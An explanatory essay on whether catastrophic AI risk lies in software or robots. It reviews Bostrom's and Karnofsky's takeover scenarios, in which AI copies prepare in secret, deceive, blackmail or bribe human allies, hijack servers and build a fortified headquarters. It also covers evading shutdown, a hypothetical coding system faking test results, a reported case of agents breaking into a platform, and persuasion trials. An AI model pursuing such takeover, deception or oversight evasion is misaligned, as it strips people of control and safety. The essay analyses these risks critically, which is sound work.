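# Is the danger of advanced AI in the software or in the robots it controls?

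## What the question is and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as recognising a face, drafting a letter or planning a route. Many researchers expect later systems to outdo people at most such work, and some of them worry that such systems could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some people who study AI risk have long argued that the danger lies in the software that makes the decisions, since it could plan, persuade, break into computers and invent without a body. They are disputing the picture common in films and newspapers, which tend to show the catastrophe as an uprising of robots. The disagreement matters in practice because a government that locates the danger in robots may see few of them and conclude that it has little to do.

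### A robot contains both

A robotic lawnmower has sensors that detect the edge of the lawn, a program that uses their readings to choose the next move, and wheels, motors and a blade that carry it out. The program is decision-making software, which forms plans and chooses actions. The wheels and blade are a physical tool, which here means anything that changes the material world on the software's instruction, such as a vehicle, a weapon or a factory machine. A robot puts the two in one casing, so people talking about "robots" easily shift from one to the other. But either can operate without the other. An engineer can run the mower's program in a simulated garden, and someone with a radio control can drive the mower without the program.

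People in this debate call an AI system bodiless when it has no machine of its own for sensing and acting in the world, even though its software runs on a physical computer. Much of the debate concerns AI agents, which use software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. It also concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Neither term implies that the system is malicious or conscious.

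### How the argument took shape

Its best-known early statement is in *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016; first published in 2014). He starts from the premise that humans owe their dominant position to a few distinctive capacities of the brain, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The fate of humans might similarly come to depend on a superintelligence, an AI whose general abilities far exceed human ones.

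Bostrom's sixth chapter, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI planning to take control of the world. He calls an ability "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. The right-hand column below is an addition to his list.

| Superpower | What it would be for | What would still do the physical part |
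|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence | Computers and electricity |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Whatever the plan calls for |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do | The people it influences |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping control | Other people's machines |
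| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Laboratories and factories |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover | Sellers and workers who take the money |

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then begins to do most of that work. Next, it prepares in secret, behaving well in the meantime and escaping control if necessary. Finally, it acts openly. Weapons and machines matter mostly in this last phase, as products of the AI's earlier thinking.

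The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the link between intelligence and power. He pointed out that the much larger growth in brain size before humans gave no animal anything like human power, and that a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. A participant in the reading group made a related point: people 20,000 years ago had little of the power that writing, stored knowledge and technology later gave their descendants. Both remarks suggest that intelligence gets much of its power from accumulated tools and knowledge, which weakens the view that intelligence is sufficient on its own. Neither implies that the danger lies in robots.

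Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the case to a general readership in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). The worry, he wrote, was never that a machine would "wake up" and turn malicious. It was that a system making and executing its own plans would use up what people need as a side effect. He cited the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire physical as well as computational resources, because they help with whatever task it has. So matter enters Russell's account as something that a plan is after. (The Forum illustrated the article with the hand of a humanoid robot.)

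Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, listed the idea that the danger lies in robots as the fourth of ten myths about AI risk. He wrote that the threat comes from potential intelligence, "not from its ability to clank around slowly with an Austrian accent". In a point-by-point reply, Richard Loosemore called this a straw man. He said that editors put a Terminator on the page to catch the eye, and that nobody serious had claimed such robots were the problem. He is probably right about the researchers, but the myth has reached legislators. In *Domination*, Matthew Butterick quotes a US congressman who justified light regulation by saying that AI's harms do not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". Butterick replies that an autonomous intelligence would have no reason to manufacture mechanical soldiers when simpler methods would use fewer resources. He calls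 the assumption that it would the Skynet fallacy, after the AI in the *Terminator* films.

The Terminator films support Armstrong's view more than he allows. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Skynet is a defence computer network that the military trusted to run everything, and that it attacks people because it classes them as a threat to itself. The metal skeletons are its equipment, so on this reading even the standard example of dangerous robots begins with software that controls many machines.

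The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* contains the most quoted version of the argument that the danger is in the software. The institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies, writes that a misaligned superhuman intelligence needs no robotic body, "merely an internet connection". Through that connection, it might outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. Even if robots were impossible to build, a very intelligent and very rich AI could pay or manipulate many people into doing its work without realizing it. The same page draws a comparison with tigers, which humans control by being smarter, not stronger. Holden Karnofsky later wrote a scenario in which AI systems can act only online.

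The tiger comparison leaves out a step, which the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates with lions. A person alone among lions, with no raw materials for building anything, gets torn apart. The *FAQ* replies that an AI would not be in that position, because it would have all of human civilisation and technology to manipulate. Its example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting a design on an internet forum. This is a good case of wealth from information alone, though it took many strangers with computers to make the design worth anything.

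*A rant against robots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and proposes replacing the word "AI" with "algorithms" so that people don't think of robots. It argues that influence comes from controlling the flow of information. YouTube's software makes millions of recommendations a minute, and the post argues that such a system shapes opinion on a scale no robot can match. It adds that an algorithm that can instruct a 3D printer to make killer drones is more dangerous than any of the drones. The printer example doesn't depend on two weaker claims in the post. One is that recommendation systems are already the most powerful entities on earth, which the post doesn't support with any measurement. The other is that robots "just aren't here", which is out of date, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers.

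### The argument in steps

Put together, these writings support an argument of roughly this form:

1. A highly capable AI system could pursue goals that its developers and users did not intend.
2. Software can exercise the abilities that such a system would most need (planning, persuasion, computer intrusion, invention, earning money) without a body of its own.
3. People, firms and computer-controlled machines already turn messages, payments and commands into physical effects.
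4. These routes can stand in for one another, so that taking away any single machine leaves the system with others.
5. Therefore the danger originates in the software and its goals, and no particular robot is necessary to it.

Premise 1 has determined opponents, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017). In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, he denies that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society for its goals yet unable to understand the trouble it was causing. Armstrong's list includes an answer to this objection, which is that a powerful AI would know what people meant, but that doesn't mean it would care. This disagreement is the same whether or not the program controls a robot, so the question about robots can be discussed without resolving it.

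Premise 3 describes ordinary commerce, but it carries a condition, which is access. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki take this up at length. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish intelligence from agency (whether the system selects and executes actions), from resources, from the authority that people delegate to it, and from coordination with other systems. They write effective power as

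P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for delegated authority, k for coordination, and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. The function has no numbers behind it and they claim none. Its use is to show how little c settles alone: a brilliant system that nobody heeds and that can reach nothing has small effects, while a mediocre one with signing authority at a bank could have large ones.

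The argument gets most of its force from the fourth premise. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues for thinking in terms of "A or B or C", where there are many partial routes and any one of them would be bad enough. An AI would need only what he calls crucial capabilities, rather than superintelligence in every respect, and he names social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. If three routes were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, because all three routes may depend on the same thing, such as months of undetected preparation, and a safeguard that catches the preparation would then block them all.

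### Origin, necessity and intervention

People who accept the argument often conclude more than it supports, because they don't separate where a danger originates, how it reaches people, and how best to protect against it. Malaria shows that these questions can have different answers. The disease originates in a parasite, but infection ordinarily requires a mosquito to carry the parasite from person to person. One of the best protections is a bed net, which keeps the mosquito away without affecting the parasite.

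For AI, the claim about origin is that a harmful plan comes from the software and its goals. If that is true, changing the goals would remove the plan, while changing the machinery would only alter how the plan unfolds. Whatever the plan's origin, physical harm requires someone or something to move matter. The origin also doesn't determine where to intervene, which depends on what is cheap, reliable and hard to get around. Sienicki and Sienicki make this last point themselves when they observe that limits on access and execution can improve safety without changing the model. For example, a printing firm that screens its orders might stop the drones even if no one understood the algorithm.

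The most damaging mistake is to conclude that an AI needs no physical means to cause harm because it needs no particular robot. Each tool may be unnecessary for some harmful plan, but every harmful plan could still need at least one tool. In the Future of Life Institute's own example, the people the AI pays or tricks do the physical work that robots would otherwise have done.

The danger still includes physical force. When the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described systems that seek "influence", a journalist at Vox took him to mean influence over people's minds. skluug quotes Christiano's correction that he was "including 'controls the military' as a central example". The physical demands grow over a longer period, because an AI system that had eliminated people would have to keep its own power stations and chip factories running. The researcher Ajeya Cotra calls this condition self-sufficient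 AI.

### Channels and the replacement test

A channel is a route from the software's output to a physical effect. Five channels cover most cases: people the system persuades, people it pays, machines it hacks, goods and laboratory services it orders, and robots.

A program might manage an apartment building's heating with the sole target of lowering the bill. In a cold week, it might decide to shut down the boiler while an elderly tenant is at home. If the boiler has a connected valve, the program can close it, using the valve as a very simple robot. If somebody unplugs the valve, the program could still leave the flat just as cold. With an email account, it could tell the caretaker that an inspector wants the boiler off. If it also had a budget, it could hire a heating engineer to turn the boiler off, and with a stolen password it could cancel the next fuel delivery.

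A replacement test made up of two questions sorts out such a case. Could the same software do the same harm without the tool, and would the tool still be dangerous if the software were replaced? For the valve, the answers are yes and no. The program could leave the flat cold in other ways, while the valve would warm the building every morning if it ran on a plain timer set by the caretaker. For the lawnmower, the answers are no and yes, because its navigation program can't cut anyone without a blade, and the blade can cut toes no matter who or what is steering.

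The drones in *A rant against robots* are an intermediate case. If someone destroys a drone, the algorithm can have another printed, so the post is right that the algorithm is harder to get rid of than any one drone. But the drones are still dangerous without the algorithm, because whoever picks one up can use it as a weapon.

The answer to the first question also depends on what the system can reach. A heating program with no email account, budget or stolen password can act only through the valve. In practice, working through people is also different from controlling the valve directly, because each extra person might notice that something is wrong. A caretaker may telephone the inspector, or an engineer may ask why anyone wants the heating off in January.

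### Does intelligence need a body?

One objection to premise 2 is that intelligence requires a body. If that is true, the premise fails, because software could never become competent enough to be dangerous without first developing that competence in a robot.

The objection has a serious tradition behind it, known as embodied cognition. Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligence needs only perception and action in the real world, and that internal models of the world merely make it more tractable. A year earlier, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had posed the related symbol grounding problem: a system that only shuffles symbols has nothing to tie them to what they stand for. A commenter under *A rant against robots* argued that babies learn by controlling their own bodies and then generalise, so a system without a body would have to start with much of that knowledge built in. The poster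 replied that the quality of a system's model of the world and its capacity for long-term planning are what matter, and doubted that a body had much to do with either.

Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence does not require a body. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as the mechanism that gives symbols consistent meaning by tying them to something outside the symbols. They then define intelligence by four properties and consider what each requires. Motivation requires that some states count as better than others, so something outside the symbols has to supply the values. Prediction, they think, does not even require grounding, since language models predict text from statistics alone. Understanding causes requires a system to act, see what changes, and correct itself, but it can do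 this in a digital environment with consistent rules. Learning from experience requires feedback and a way to use it to improve, which programs have long had in chess and Go.

Ma and Narayanan illustrate intelligence without a body with an agent that operates on the internet and has to earn a certain sum in a fixed time. It sells code fixes, builds small tools, compares what each line of work earns, and does more of what pays. A cooperative human transfers the money, passes the identity checks and gets around the barriers against bots, but contributes no ideas. The example equally illustrates the need for a channel through which to act, because the agent does all the thinking but still can't use the bank without a person.

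The reply depends on its definitions, as it acknowledges, and anyone who counts bodily skill as part of intelligence can reject the four properties. It also concedes that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. Although software can learn something about gravity from video, the reply allows that a body may be the only feasible way to acquire physical intuition, the practical feel for how objects behave. An AI with weak physical intuition would be worse at planning anything that involves pipes, cells or moving parts, but it would be at much less of a disadvantage in writing a convincing letter or finding a flaw in a program.

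Brooks's own yardsticks for software have not held up well. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first computing course. The *Superintelligence FAQ* has since been updated to note that GPT-4, a language model with no body, can write computer programs. This does not refute the embodied view of intelligence in general, but it shows that one of the relevant skills can develop without a body.

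Sienicki and Sienicki answer the objection "AI has no body" by noting that some deployments include a robot and others don't, and that embodiment is one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They cite two studies of language models that use tools. In ReAct, a model alternates between written reasoning and actions in a test environment. Toolformer trains a model to call outside programs and use the results. Both studies show a model's text leading to actions under experimental conditions, but Sienicki and Sienicki add that neither establishes unrestricted autonomy or the reliable operation of critical infrastructure. They write that a robotic body can give a system more options, but that the physical consequences depend on which actions its interfaces permit and how tightly people have constrained them.

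## Planning and numbers: AI that can act only online

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a few hundred million AI systems could defeat humanity. By "defeat" he means that they kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The systems in his scenario are no smarter than people and have no bodies, but each copy can do whatever a skilled person could do from a computer at home. He leaves aside why they would attempt this and assumes that they want to and that they coordinate.

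Karnofsky's AI systems win because there are so many of them, unlike Bostrom's AI, which relies on being far cleverer than its opponents. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about them, and should worry about AI without bodies in the same way.

### Counting the copies

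The huge population comes from a difference in cost. Developers train a model once, at great expense, and can then run each copy of it cheaply. Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing it would take to match human intellectual work. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. He assumes that human-level AI arrives in about 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first by the second gives the total running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

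10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 317 million years. A developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each with the same amount of computing it used for training. Karnofsky points out that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and more than a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves. It also equals about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population of five billion.

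Because the result is a ratio, a tenfold error in either figure changes it tenfold. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times the report's central estimate of the computing available in 2036. Changing them one at a time gives very different populations:

| Computing for training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for one year |
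|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 320 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | about 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | about 3 million |

Three million skilled workers would still match the US armed forces in number, but they would not rival humanity. Karnofsky says that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would raise his figure. That is possible because an owner who needs more hardware to train a model can then use it to run more copies. The initial population of human-level AIs would therefore be smaller if a new training method made them easier to create by reducing the computing needed.

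The ratio also doesn't account for price. In 2021 a dollar bought very roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³⁰ would have cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of what the world economy produced that year. Prices would have to fall a long way by 2036, or a government would have to pay. But at the 2021 price, running one copy for a year would cost only about $32,000. That is much less than an American software engineer earns, so a copy that could do an engineer's work would pay for itself.

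### From copies to a headquarters

Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money as scientists, engineers and traders do, and to spend it on hardware that runs more copies. Some would also research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. The population could then reach billions, with its own economy at least as large as the human one.

The earnings are more plausible than their speed. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would have to divide and sequence the work and stop people from undoing each other's work. Many inventions also earn nothing until somebody has built a prototype, run trials, satisfied a regulator and found buyers, which can take more than ten years for a new drug. Trading avoids these delays, but millions of equally skilled traders would compete for the same profits. AI supervisors might solve the management problem, and a company could borrow against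 its inventions before selling them.

There is now some evidence about the research half of the loop. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside the AI developer Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. The public has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, so people were still directing the work, whereas Karnofsky's copies would be doing it for themselves.

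With money, the copies could recruit human allies. Karnofsky suggests they might use deception, blackmail, bribery with valuable inventions, or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies would mainly be useful for renting servers and buying land in their own names, so that the authorities saw only people going about their business. Alternatively, the copies could exploit security holes in their own company's servers and pretend to do normal work while using the machines for themselves.

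These steps lead to what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where AI systems can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. They would use it to build robots, drones and other military equipment, develop biological weapons, or prepare to disable computers around the world. The site might become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with some small countries.

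So a plan that starts online ends with land, buildings and weapons. The software makes the decisions, people sign the leases and do the early construction, and machines may take over later. Karnofsky offers substitutes for nearly every tool in the plan, so no particular robot is essential, but he offers none for physical security of some kind. Without it, somebody else can still turn off the hardware the AI copies run on. His main scenario also lets the AI act offline fairly early, because he expects businesses and armies to have given AI systems control of vehicles, robots and drones by then. He adds that the danger does not strictly depend on this.

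A misaligned AI could get a headquarters more easily if the United States and China were racing to build human-level AI in 2036. Each country would have reason to put its research in a fortified site with its own power supply and missile defenses. A misaligned system there would already have much of what Karnofsky's copies must acquire by stealth, because its own government would be guarding it. But the race could also interrupt Karnofsky's scenario. A rival might sabotage the site before the system was ready, or the government that owned the site might use the hardware for drones and surveillance instead of running millions of civilian researchers.

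Building only a few AI systems would not necessarily help. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", where the tinder is all the computing hardware that AI could use but doesn't yet. One system that broke into enough servers to make a few copies of itself could recruit some allies, earn money and rent more servers, and from outside it might look like a small trading firm. So a limit on the number of AI systems would also need some control over who can use large amounts of computing.

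### How much is a better plan worth?

Bostrom's list of superpowers included strategizing, and many people fear that an advanced AI would out-plan humanity as a chess program out-plans a beginner. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that this advantage would be small. They separate short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term ones, such as choosing a company's strategy for the next decade. An engineer can check a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can be confident about the strategy until the company has tried it.

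The argument's main comparison is with weather forecasting. Elaborate models beat simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods, until the best forecast is close to the seasonal average. If politics and business are similarly chaotic, extra intelligence will help a great deal with medium-term predictions but very little with longer-term ones, and AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

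Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Male doctors scored on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it, although they earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, companies would pick their leaders from the top thousandth of the population.

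Barak and Edelman also think that long-range planning is hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for good results. If the reward comes only after many steps, and each step might lead to a dead end, the system will seldom reach the reward and so will have little to learn from. With a 1 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, for example, it would get through 500 steps less than once in a hundred attempts. They therefore expect that most powerful systems will be trained on short tasks.

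The evidence about chief executives is weak. Their high pay suggests that companies value some ability that the army didn't test, and an AI might acquire it. A commenter under the essay also disputed the division between engineers and leaders, pointing out that scientists follow long programmes too. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

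The argument from chaos is better, but it applies to forecasts more than to plans. Someone who can't predict the next decade can still expect to be better off with more money, more computers and more friends. These can keep growing over long periods, whereas the weather returns to its average. An AI with poor foresight could gather resources and decide later what to do with them, which is roughly what the AI copies Karnofsky describes do.

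An AI could also be dangerous without making long plans. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking and at parts of scientific discovery, both of which they class as work for engineers and scientists. Breaking into computers, copying itself and designing a weapon would be a series of short jobs of this kind. Their argument is therefore a reason to think a brilliant, decades-long scheme is less likely, but not that a quick and fairly crude one would be any harder.

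Their more important point against Karnofsky is that people would have short-term AI systems of their own to help them against a hostile AI by finding security holes, checking software and watching other systems. If people could trust those systems, his 300 million copies might face a comparable number on the human side. But Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems people relied on for help would join the attack.

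Which of them is right depends largely on whether training on short tasks can produce long-term goals. Barak and Edelman say that such a goal would emerge reliably only if it was connected with doing well in training. This could happen, for example, if a coding system learned to fake its test results and its developers penalised it whenever they found out, even months later. The system might learn to be honest, or it might learn to fake only what nobody would ever discover. In the second case, it would be earning its rewards by looking months ahead.

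### What the tests of long tasks measure

Karnofsky's copies would have to work for long periods without supervision, and METR produces the best-known measurements of AI's progress towards this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length means the time a human expert takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

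The horizon has grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and failed too few to show its limit.

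The difficulty added by a tenfold increase in task length also varies with the starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

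The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that these computer tasks cover only programming and AI research, and that the chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR on how its original tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every answer, no task involves other autonomous agents, and few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. An attempt to seize power would involve opponents who adapt, and a single mistake might expose it.

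The 50 per cent threshold matters for the same reason. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes a 50 per cent success rate as very useful to a programmer who checks the output and discards the failures, but it puts the requirement for unsupervised commercial use at 95 per cent or more. A secret plan with five stages, each with an even chance of working, would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Millions of copies could make millions of attempts, but only if nobody noticed the early failures.

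In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that even ordinary research work is harder for AI than the benchmark suggests. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the company's models had much shorter time horizons on its real research tasks than on the benchmark. The horizon on those tasks at an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

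METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

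This supports part of Barak and Edelman's case. They expected AI to do best at work that somebody can evaluate on its own terms, and it has. They associated such work with short time horizons, but models can now do some checkable tasks that take a person many hours. Being able to check the result seems to matter at least as much as how long the work takes, and a strategy for taking power would be very hard to check in advance.

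### Can people switch it off?

*A rant against robots* argues that unplugging a machine can stop a robot whose plug is within reach, but not a distributed algorithm, which runs on many machines at once. It says that even Google's chief executive probably couldn't stop the company's search engine, and that stopping Bitcoin would mean unplugging the whole Internet. Bitcoin keeps working when some of its computers fail or send false messages, which is called Byzantine fault tolerance. According to the post, any very capable AI would probably make sure that it had the same property.

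A commenter answered that distributed systems are harder to build than ordinary ones, and that an AI would begin on particular computers with an off switch, even if it later spread. The commenter gave AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an example. Another reader pointed out that AlphaGo was running on several computers when it first beat a professional player.

Both are right, because a system can run on many machines and still have one owner. Strangers around the world run Bitcoin's computers, and none of them can order the others to stop. But a company that spreads a model over thousands of chips can still own them all, and can cut the power to all of them. Fault tolerance wouldn't prevent that, because it only protects a system when a minority of its machines go wrong.

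Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, run in large data centres whose locations and operators are known. Karnofsky accepts that people could drastically reduce the number of AIs by attacking or shutting down the few areas that hold most of the servers, which is why the AI copies in his scenario need a headquarters.

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it announced a broader pause, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them that involved software tools. These pauses are good evidence that a developer can interrupt its own advanced AI, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a system that has already copied itself to computers the developer doesn't control. They also came after incidents had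 alerted the company, whereas the copies Karnofsky describes would mostly behave well until they were ready.

Hiding enough copies would be difficult, though. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population could fit in a relatively small space, perhaps underground. By his figures, a million copies would need 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A modern AI chip provides roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and uses about a kilowatt, including cooling, so the copies would need about 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts, as much electricity as a small city. A human ally could put a false name on the lease, but the electricity company would still know where the power was going, and somebody would have to replace broken chips in person.

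## Persuasion: trials against debate champions and canvassers

An AI system that needs somebody to sign a lease or replace a broken chip has to get that person to cooperate, and one way is persuasion. Persuasion is among the easiest to test of the abilities a bodiless AI might use, because researchers can run the conversations safely and measure what people think before and after.

The most demanding test so far comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint (a paper released before peer review). Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also supported the research. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which AI systems and people competed to persuade 6,923 strangers in 18,978 conversations.

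### How the trials worked

In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

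The researchers looked for humans who could beat the AI at persuasion. Before the first experiment, they held a four-round tournament for 1,154 crowd workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI, with a separate group of random crowd workers as a baseline. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten statements that everyone would argue about, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

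| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points, with 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | The statements a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
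| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average, and debaters typing into the same chat window moved them nearly two-thirds as far. The AI systems led on all ten statements. When the researchers allowed for chance, no individual human in the first two experiments matched the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the human group.

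The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own old conversations. They came back writing longer messages with more facts in them, but their improvement of 1 point was small enough to be chance. (The table understates the effect on the gap, because the last row compares the debaters only with the AI's results in the same experiment. On that basis, their deficit before coaching was 6.0 points.)

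### The AI was faster, not more insightful

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI systems produced 294 words in less than a second. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders wait as long as a debater would and keep their messages about as short. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

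The slower AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This correlation doesn't explain why making more claims works. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

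The AI systems in these experiments won by doing what human persuaders do, but much faster than anyone can type. They showed little sign of the ability that people who worry about superintelligent persuasion often imagine, which is to understand a listener so well that they can find exactly the right words. Limits on the speed and length of messages would therefore remove the advantage within each conversation without changing the model. The limits would not reduce the number of conversations, however, and the owner of a program slowed to human speed could still run thousands of copies at once, each as good as a coached debating champion.

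### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation with an AI or a canvasser, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

Participants gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI, and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore describe the AI as more than three times as effective. This ratio is less certain than the difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1), because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI got 6 more people in every 100 to give something, and it got larger gifts from those who gave.

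Using text may have handicapped the canvassers, who could not build trust with their voices or faces. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so nobody could paste in a prepared answer. Both restrictions make the result weaker evidence about doorstep conversations. But a misaligned AI working over the Internet could also use text, and many people now conduct much of their lives through text.

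### What makes a model more persuasive

A year earlier, much of the same team had suggested that AI might overtake elite human persuaders by producing information quickly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues, mainly to find out what makes one model more persuasive than another.

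Larger models were moderately more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers assumed were the same size differed by 3.5 points. The team also trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. This raised a small open model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older and much larger GPT-4o.

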